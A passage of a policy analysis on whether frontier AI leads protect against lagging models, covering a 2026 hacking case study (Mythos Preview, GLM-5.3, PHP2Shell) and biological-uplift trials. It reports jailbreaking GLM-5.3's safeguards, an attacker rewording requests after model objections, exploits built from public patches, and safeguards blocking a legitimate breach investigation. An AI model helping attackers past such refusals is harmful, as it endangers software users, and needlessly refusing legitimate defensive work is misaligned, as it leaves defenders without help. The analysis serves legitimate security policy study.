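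A × (N − D) / N

The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw. Suppose the system has ten flaws and both sides always find the same number:

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero days |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search more, the attacker benefits at first because they mostly find different flaws, but the defender benefits later as it finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where small armies leave gaps along a border and large enough armies fill them. If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws while the lag stays the same, members could become less safe for some years and then safer.

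The model also shows that relative thresholds rely on an assumption about how much the flaws found by each side overlap. Suppose the leaders' system finds eight of the ten flaws and the non-party's weaker system finds five. If the two searches are independent, the attacker still has one zero day on average. If the eight include all five, the attacker has none. People who expect a better model to defend against a worse one are assuming something close to the second case. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than human searchers do, which would favour defenders, but they do not claim to know how large the effect is.

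They also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, although programmers add new code all the time. Defenders can win in the long run only if they find most of the flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

Garfinkel and Dafoe set out four conditions that together are enough to produce this shift from attack to defence. First, fully defending a point must defeat any attack there. Second, with enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. Third, at lower investment, some points must remain weak. Fourth, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point.

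Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship and the ship fires ten interceptors, one at each. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, and half of the missiles that get through hit the ship, the ship suffers one hit on average. With a hundred missiles and a hundred interceptors, it suffers ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the ship could solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. If they are right, more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

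Even where full coverage is possible, defenders may not be able to afford it. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, observes that older automated hacking tools were cheap to run, whereas the most powerful AI systems increasingly need a lot of computing power for each use. Suppose a thorough search of one program with the best model costs $10,000. A country that relies on 100,000 programs would have to spend $1 billion to check them all, while an attacker could check ten for $100,000 and would need to find a way into only one.

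Defenders do have some advantages, though. Many organisations use the same software, so one search for flaws can protect all of them, while an attacker has to pay for its own. Leaders may also have far more computing power, as the United States does now. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders could use it to run many more copies of a model than a follower can, even if the follower's model is just as good. This computing advantage is greatest against individuals and smallest against well-funded states, so the same lead may protect members from a non-party's criminals but not from its government.

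### Copying a rival's strategy

A more general argument for relying on a lead comes from game theory. In board games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could copy it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) extended this idea to competition with AI systems that do not share human aims. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much.

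If this holds for countries too, members with most of the world's resources should be able to keep most of the world's influence. When a non-party finds a better way to run factories or design chips, the members can copy it. A non-party would then need more resources than the members before it could dominate them.

Christiano proposed this as an assumption to use in arguments and gave exceptions. A group that cares less about the long run than its rivals will end up with less long-run influence. People may also hand their resources to an AI system that seems trustworthy but has other aims. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai added that people may not understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it, even when their own AI systems could. By the same reasoning, a non-party whose officials let AI systems act freely could gain on members whose officials insist on understanding every step.

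The strategy-stealing assumption is also about influence, but many of the harms members fear are not contests for influence. If a non-party doubles its steel production by a new method, members can keep their share of the market by using the method too, but they gain nothing by copying someone in the non-party who releases a virus. The assumption therefore offers some support for a relative threshold in economic competition, but almost none for one in biological weapons.

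### When the defence is unaffordable or does not reach everyone

For some harms, every available defence may cost more than societies are willing to pay. Biological weapons are the most likely example. Otto and SammyDMartin judge that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in hacking, though they describe these ratings as speculative.

Toner would answer that a defence doesn't have to be the same kind of technology as the attack. For example, stockpiled masks can slow an outbreak whatever virus caused it. This helps only if governments buy the masks and slowing the outbreak is enough. Where it isn't, members of the agreement can only try to stop the capability from spreading. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to do this for the worst capabilities, though they doubt that anyone could control the spread completely.

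The law can also prevent a defence from operating across borders. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that a defensive AI system has to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does, while an attacker can use stolen money and hacked computers. A police AI system could act only on its own state's territory, and a military one could start a war by acting abroad. Operating legally also gives defenders some advantages, such as public trust, open access to money and staff, and help from the authorities.

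People outside the agreement may get no defence. Corsi and colleagues note that communities with poor internet connections or little technical expertise may be unable to use AI to protect themselves, even though AI-driven attacks can reach them. Members may also hesitate to share their best models with non-parties for fear of arming an attacker. Anthropic restricted early use of Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in Project Glasswing, which reduced the danger of misuse but limited who could use it to search for flaws.

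Members can get around part of this problem by sharing the finished defence and keeping the model to themselves. A town in a non-party can install a software repair without using the model that wrote it. Members have a selfish reason to help, since a virus can cross borders and attackers can use hacked computers in one country to attack another. But the repairs cover only software that someone in a member state thought worth checking, which may not include a program that is common in the non-party and rare elsewhere.

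### Features that make a lead protective

Whether a lead protects people depends on the harm as well as on the length of the lead. A lead is most likely to protect them when the harm has these features:

- The dangerous capability appears first in models that the leaders own and test, so that they learn of it before a follower has it.
- The capability that makes the attack possible also helps people build the defence.
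- Defenders can find the problem, fix it and deploy the fix in less time than the lag plus the time an attacker needs to prepare.
- The attacker has a limited number of openings, and defenders can afford to close nearly all of them.
- A defence keeps working after it is in place, even when attackers get stronger models.
- The defence reaches everyone at risk, including people in countries with no advanced AI of their own.
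- A single successful attack does limited damage, so that people can recover and repair what went wrong.

The last feature determines how strictly members should apply the others. Members can accept some months of exposure, and learn from the attacks that succeed, if one failure means a week without online banking. A defence that is usually ready in time is not good enough when one failure could kill millions of people.

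## Hacking: what happened when open models caught up with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks, called exploits, without human help. The company kept it off the market because it expected other developers' models to gain the same ability soon and wanted defenders to have it first. By the end of August anyone could download a Chinese model that was nearly as good. Although it was not a planned experiment, what happened from April to November is the best evidence so far on whether leaders can use a head start in hacking to strengthen defenses.

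### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That total includes flaws whether or not users have installed a fix.

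Three weeks after the announcement, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that users had not yet patched.

It is unclear how much of the repair work depended on Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it, and that the security firm Aisle claimed its own system beat it in several tests. If so, defenders would have fixed some of the 10,000 flaws anyway, and Glasswing deserves less credit than the total suggests. But attackers could have used other tools to find those flaws too, so the defenders' head start on them was shorter than the time open models took to catch up with Mythos Preview.

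### GLM-5.3

On Friday 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, during which only selected security partners could use it. The journalists Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. The plan resembled Anthropic's Glasswing, but gave partners two weeks of early access instead of months.

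*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify a model. If the weights came out on schedule on 28 August, the release came 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That lag of a little under five months is towards the lower end of the four to seven months that AISI had measured for earlier open-weight models.

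How close GLM-5.3 came to closed models depends on the task and on the closed model chosen for comparison. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares its scores with those of Mythos 5, a later and stronger model than Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the result of Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | Reported by |
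|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | eWeek |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | eWeek |
| Attack-building tasks done in six hours (ExploitGym) | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | eWeek |
| Anthropic's exploit-building attempts | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 | Blanco |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | 160 | Mythos Preview: 165 | Mantell and Stewart |

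If Anthropic gave both models 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 succeeded in about 12% of them and Mythos Preview in about 14%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at detecting flaws but was far behind at turning them into attacks. The matching scores may overstate its ability, because three models from three companies all scored about 84% on CyberGym, which suggests that the test no longer separates the best models.

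Outside evaluators also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models but behind the leading models. Fasano and colleagues quote a 17 September assessment in which CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes a test by the security company Irregular, which asked the model to carry out 13 attacks on simulated networks, each with several interdependent stages. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models began making similar progress in December 2025, with GPT-5.2. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

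Irregular also found a reason to distrust scores on a separate test, in which the model had to spot flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, GLM-5.3 had drawn on a remembered copy of the original code. A model that remembers the original can spot the flaw by comparison, which it can't do with code it has never seen. Closed models also draw on remembered code, so the problem affects comparisons with them less than it affects claims about what any model can do with unfamiliar software.

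GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview differed most in who could misuse them. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this finding, but in October GLM-5.3 also helped independent researchers at Epoch AI attack a web browser, and no provider's safeguards blocked them.

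In November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that the model had helped to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to produce 948 exploits that give an attacker greater control of a Linux computer. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits unaided, but it had not reached parity with the frontier. Members of an agreement would therefore have counted GLM-5.3 as dangerous from August if they had set an absolute threshold at the level of Mythos Preview, or as very nearly so if they went by Epoch AI's index, but not if they had set a relative threshold near parity.

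### How a published repair can help an attacker

Publishing a repair for a software flaw can briefly increase the danger from it, although people who defend the relative threshold expect a repair to end that danger. Anyone can read the code of an open-source program such as Firefox, including each change its programmers make, so a skilled reader can work out the flaw from the published repair. Users remain vulnerable during the patch gap, the time between the publication of a repair and its arrival on their machines in the next version of the program.

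Attackers have always been able to exploit the patch gap, but doing so used to take a lot of time and expertise, or access to a frontier model. Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an open-weight model had removed that obstacle. The study imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources and gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The model could use only information that was public on the day each version came out.

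It succeeded against all six, each time building a web page that could read files from any visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours.

Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the conditions an attacker would face. A real attacker might not need the offline copy but would have to do some of the other preparation, so a first attack would probably cost more than $1,000 and later ones about that much. Published repairs were not enough by themselves, because every attack on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw to get past protections that would otherwise have stopped it. Ament and colleagues reported this flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.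 The researchers expect the repair to make further attacks of this kind harder.

They also spent around $100,000 trying to do the same to Google's Chrome browser, and failed. Chrome may be better protected. Ament and colleagues warn against concluding much from the failure, since the attempt might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due out in early November, as a model that might succeed.

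The patch gap changes the timing condition for protection. An attacker who learns of a flaw from its repair does so on the day the repair is published, however far the attacker's own model is behind the frontier. Protection then depends only on how long the attack takes to build and how long the repair takes to reach users. Suppose Mozilla publishes a repair seven days before it releases the version that contains it, and a user installs that version three days after its release. If an attacker needs two days to build the attack, the user is exposed for eight days. If Mozilla kept the repair private until the release, the same user would be exposed for one day.

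So the leaders' defensive work can pass information to followers. GLM-5.3 may be much worse than a frontier model at finding unknown flaws, but once somebody else has found a flaw and repaired it in public, GLM-5.3 only has to understand the repair, which is easier. A programme such as Glasswing finds thousands of flaws and so leads to thousands of repairs, and each public repair briefly helps any attacker with a good enough model. Users are safer once they have installed a repair, so this is not an argument against fixing flaws, but users who install repairs late may be worse off for a while than if no defender had looked for the flaws.

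Keeping source code secret offers only limited protection. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can identify the fixes in compiled Windows programs. Ament and colleagues have not tried this with open-weight models but expect those models to get better at it. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, and that they deliver them faster. Neither step requires a better AI model than the attacker's. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which is still slower than an attack that takes two days.

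### Black October

The Firefox attacks took place in a laboratory, but the events that people online named "Black October" affected real systems and are harder to interpret. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) traces the name to a rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in the second half of the month, including one in GitLab, a platform for storing code, and two in PHP, a programming language. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) also applies the name to reported attacks. The label therefore covers both flaws found by defenders and break-ins by criminals, and a rise in the number of flaws found could mean that defence is working.

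The PHP case is the best documented. About 70% of websites use PHP, according to an estimate cited in *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Two flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take control of the computer behind a website without a password. Mowshowitz reports that several groups found them with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI. The bug had been in the language for 14 years, and someone noticed it in 2024, but nobody thought it was important then.

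Defenders had only a few days. On Friday 16 October Dan Lorenc, whose team later helped to test the repairs, learned that a problem in PHP was about to become public. Knowing only that the problem was in PHP, the team found the same flaw that night by asking a frontier model, in very general terms, to look for serious vulnerabilities in the program. The next day Amazon recorded someone trying to exploit the flaws, though EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) notes that Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system.

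The PHP Foundation announced that fixes would come out at 14:00 UTC on Wednesday 21 October. Lorenc decided to ship fixed versions early, and the fixes stopped being secret more than six hours before the scheduled release. Without waiting for the fixes, the forum 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the art site Fur Affinity and several smaller sites went offline. The Internet Archive came under attack and was offline for part of a day. Its staff used Claude to write fixes for the old versions of PHP they were running, and used AI models on their own machines to simulate attacks before putting the site back up.

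Large-scale attempts to exploit the flaws began soon after the patches came out, and many servers run outdated versions of PHP, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) puts the number of attempts in the millions. Meanwhile, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes how many server administrators spent the day trying to find out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had taken effect.

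It is much less clear whether many of those attempts succeeded. On 26 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave civilian agencies until Thursday to install the fixes. But CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, and it would not discuss victims (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. The next day, Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that some attacks had worked. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the new evidence "by far the highest quality confirmation" of attacks (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). Attackers probably broke into some systems, but these reports do not establish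 how many or how much damage they did.

They give even less support to the idea that open-weight models caused Black October. A closed frontier model found the PHP flaws, and its users reported them. Attackers may then have exploited the flaws with GLM-5.3, with other AI models, or without AI. Reports of attacks elsewhere show criminals using AI. In October, The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) described extortionists who targeted an estimated 62 organisations, using AI agents that proposed steps for a human to approve. In August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. But as of 6 October, according to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

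### Whether an open-weight Mythos would have been "fine"

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued from this absence of attacks that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that they would have been an acceleration of existing trends. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of capability, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed.

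He was responding to strong predictions. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had warned that the effects of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", because attackers would have previously unknown flaws to exploit in nearly all software.

Lambert's evidence bears on these predictions less than it first appears to, because they concerned attackers getting Mythos-level ability when defenders had not prepared. GLM-5.3 arrived after Glasswing's defenders had been at work for almost five months. A quiet September could mean that the danger was never great, as Lambert thinks, or that the head start had reduced it, as those who favour a relative threshold would predict. The first explanation would mean that Anthropic could have released the model, and the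 second that withholding it kept September quiet.

A month is also a short time for damage to become visible, because criminals need time to build new tools around a model and victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. However, "could be severe" is so hedged that hardly any outcome would refute it, and Wiblin's disaster scenario depended on a release that never took place.

By 30 October, after the PHP disclosures, Lambert still largely stood by his argument but was now "nervous about it". He noted that he is no expert in computer security, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make. He still expected people to muddle through. He took reports that emergency responders were overstretched as a sign that the system was working, and thought the Firefox study partly supported him, since an attacker with a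 working exploit still has to get people to visit the malicious page. He did not treat a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as a guide to new harm, because that industry has always suffered hacks.

Joshua Saxe had argued in the other direction before GLM-5.3 existed. His *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* holds that a weaker model which attackers can run in private is more dangerous than a stronger one behind a company's service. A hacker who uses a closed model leaves records with the company that runs it, which investigators may later read, while one who runs GLM-5.2 on eight high-end chips in a warehouse leaves no such records. Saxe expected a black market to grow up around services that run models privately, and wanted as many defenders as possible to have the best models, even if attackers sometimes got access too.

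A case described in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) suggests that the records are a weaker deterrent than Saxe supposes. A young man in Addis Ababa used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He hid his identity so poorly that he edited his CV, which had his full name on it, on the computer from which he launched the attacks. The models objected a total of ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request, insisted that he had permission, and carried on. Uren concludes that a model cannot distinguish a criminal from a legitimate security tester without information about who is asking and why.

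Uren argues from this, and from the progress of open-weight models, that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desk at home. He considers keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and thinks the only option left is the slow work of making government and private systems harder to break into. GLM-5.3 came out two months later and confirmed much of his forecast. But his argument shows only that members cannot permanently keep a capability from spreading. Delaying the spread can still help, because the work he recommends takes time.

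Open-weight models also help some defenders, which complicates any plan to suppress these models. Z.ai lists 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models found in 269 open-source projects, and offers to scan such projects for their maintainers. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, because safeguards prevented American frontier models from helping. Lambert cites this kind of balance as a reason to keep open models available. How much this matters depends on whether small defenders use the models or whether attackers adopt them faster, which nobody has measured.

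### Whom the head start protected

The evidence is consistent with the head start having partly protected people whose software has a capable maker and updates itself. Defenders found thousands of flaws before GLM-5.3 came out, and no one has publicly tied a disaster to its release. Chrome withstood $100,000 worth of attempts. But every version of Firefox tested could still be attacked cheaply six months after Glasswing began, even though Mozilla is also a capable maker.

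There is little sign that people who run old software without much technical help have been protected. Selected defenders had privileged access for half a year, yet two critical flaws remained in the programming language behind most websites. When the fixes came out, many operators could not tell whether they needed them. An up-to-date list of their own software would have let them check, but a stronger model at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have.

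Researchers could estimate in a laboratory how much the head start helped. They could take a few hundred widely used programs as they stood in April 2026 and in late August, and have GLM-5.3 attack both versions under the same limits of time and money. If it broke many of the April versions and few of the August ones, the preparation time helped a lot. If it broke about as many of each, defenders had mostly fixed flaws that a follower would not have found, and Glasswing's total of 10,000 would mean little for safety. The researchers would have to guard against the problem Irregular noticed, which is that a model may remember repairs that were public when its developer trained it. That would make the April versions look weaker than they were.

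They would then need to know how many machines were still running the April versions in September. A laboratory result about patched software applies only to people who have installed the patches, and for PHP even the US government was unsure how many of its systems were affected.

Counting real attacks is harder. Investigators seldom learn which AI model a hacker used, and attacks with open-weight models leave the fewest traces because, as Saxe points out, hackers can use those models privately. A lack of attacks attributed to these models is therefore weak evidence that there were no such attacks. Measures that do not depend on attribution, such as insurers' payments for break-ins or hours of hospital downtime, would be better evidence when compared with the trend before August. Both sides would also have to agree in advance which results would count as "fine" and which as a disaster.

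GPT-6 Cyber revealed at least 81 flaws in Firefox that Mozilla still did not know about after seven months of searches with Mythos-class models. This is another test of whether Mozilla can repair flaws before an open-weight model can find them unaided. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, such a model will appear between March and June 2027. Attackers can learn of the flaws sooner by reading the repairs as Mozilla publishes them.

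## Biological weapons: a harm that may need no parity

Defences against a biological attack are mostly physical, unlike software repairs. They include vaccines, surveillance that spots an outbreak early, masks and other protective equipment, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Building them can take years, as Amodei estimated for an engineered pandemic, whereas open-weight models trail the frontier by months.

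An attacker also needs only enough help to finish one weapon, however good the leaders' models are. Suppose a country needs three years to protect its population and the lag is six months. The timing formula then gives two and a half years of exposure, and doubling the lag only cuts this to two. This is the strongest case for an absolute threshold, but it assumes that models give attackers real help and that a lead in AI does little to speed up the defences.

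### Thresholds for novices and for experts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two biological thresholds. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to "create known biological or chemical threats". It measures this assistance against what people could do with the tools of 2021. A model is Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete every step of making a biological threat without a human. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and would halt development of a Critical one until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough.

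Both are absolute thresholds. Because the baseline is 2021, a model can count as High even if it adds nothing to what last year's models could do. OpenAI tracks only harms that are immediate or that nobody can feasibly remedy. It also states a premise about defence that many people leave unsaid, that a novel agent would meet "few available societal safeguards".

Anthropic drew a similar line in the policy under which it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The policy's lower level covered significant help to people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, in making and using such weapons, and its higher level covered substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses resources instead of education, and its threshold is met when help to actors with low to medium resources adds to expected harm on a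 severe scale.

The companies have treated models as crossing the novice threshold since mid-2025. Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5 as High. Both did so as a precaution, without proof that a novice could succeed. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early warning for its threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI rated its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, as High in biology, which is below Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

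These definitions may change. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework because an Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that block dangerous requests were switched off.

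Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received training only in safety and how to use an LLM. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of 77 did so with AI (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%).

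Other results slightly favoured the AI group. It did better in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

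The trial was too small to detect any but a very large effect on the main measure. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A repeat would need more than 300 people in each group to raise that chance to 80%. The trial gives good reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 enabled novices to make viruses in eight weeks, but it cannot exclude a smaller effect that would still matter if many people tried.

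A year later, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026). They looked at a planning step that people could complete entirely on a computer before starting lab work. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group passed this step but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill.

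But the notebooks showed that many of those 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, so practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed and wrong advice from the models was a larger one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They cannot know how many of the other participants would have succeeded with a sound plan, but their finding does mean that nobody should use the 2025 result to estimate how much a current model would help a novice.

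### Novices at a computer

AI helped far more when the whole task was done on a computer ("in silico"). Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat the experts, who had used the internet but not AI.

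The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so a novice who outscored them had not necessarily learned to do their job. The models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. Nearly 90% of participants told Zhang and colleagues that they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Earlier trials had mostly found no clear effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists four from 2024 and 2025 (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In one, 15 teams planned attacks with or without AI, and in another, Anthropic tested 30 experts. The other two were laboratory trials with eight and ten participants. None found significant uplift, though the results of the ten-person trial leaned in AI's favour. But Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own longer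 planning trials found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision about Claude Opus 4.

### Why the results disagree

Many of the tests measure different things. An exam measures what a model knows when an expert writes the question. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. In their study, participants with AI lost confidence in it between the second week and the eighth. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any model, perhaps because people learn more from watching someone handle cells than from reading about it.

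Models can also fail to use knowledge they have. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics and asked what experiment to run next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the knowledge. A novice whose experiment has failed needs this kind of judgement and cannot supply the hint.

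Laboratory skill may still be a weaker barrier than people assume. Jia, Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which experts had expected to be hard. Robots could also replace some manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, includes a real laboratory demonstration in which an older OpenAI model wrote and ran the instructions for a robot that joined pieces of DNA.

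The exam results and the trial are compatible because, by mid-2025, models had expert knowledge, but novices extracted only part of it and received some wrong advice at the decisive step. Better models will give correct advice there and may need less skilful questions. They will help less with getting a laboratory and materials, which Hong and colleagues provided in the trial.

### From gpt-oss to the open-weight models of late 2026

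In August 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release the weights of its gpt-oss model. Anyone who downloaded the weights could retrain the model for harm, so OpenAI tested this itself before release. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by training it, with access to a web browser, on tasks related to creating biological threats.

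The version of gpt-oss modified to be more dangerous performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold, so gpt-oss was below that absolute threshold too. The modified version was also at most marginally better at biology than open-weight models that people could already download. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results.

Judging a model against existing models or against a fixed capability level gave the same result in 2025, but the results can differ. A model could be well above the High level and still add nothing to what is already available. The comparison with existing models would then support release, while the fixed level would not.

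That may now be the situation. By January 2026, Kimi K2.5 was level on Epoch AI's general index with GPT-5, which OpenAI had treated as High. The index doesn't specifically measure biology, but results on biology tests suggest the same thing. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on four tests that SecureBio runs.

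| Test | Expert reference score | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | Kimi K3: 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | Kimi K3: 47.9% |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | GLM-5.2: 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | Beam: 61% |

Even the weakest of the 13 scored 48.3% on the pathogen test, which is above the experts' score. The 13 included gpt-oss, which OpenAI had judged to be below High even after deliberately making it more dangerous. Outscoring the experts therefore doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold, and members who used such a score as their trigger would have reacted to nearly every open-weight model.

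Models differ more in how often they refuse dangerous requests than in their knowledge. Of 398 such requests, Beam refused about 65%, gpt-oss 61% and Meta's Muse Glimmer 77%, while no other model refused more than 36%. Anyone with a model's weights can remove the refusals with further training.

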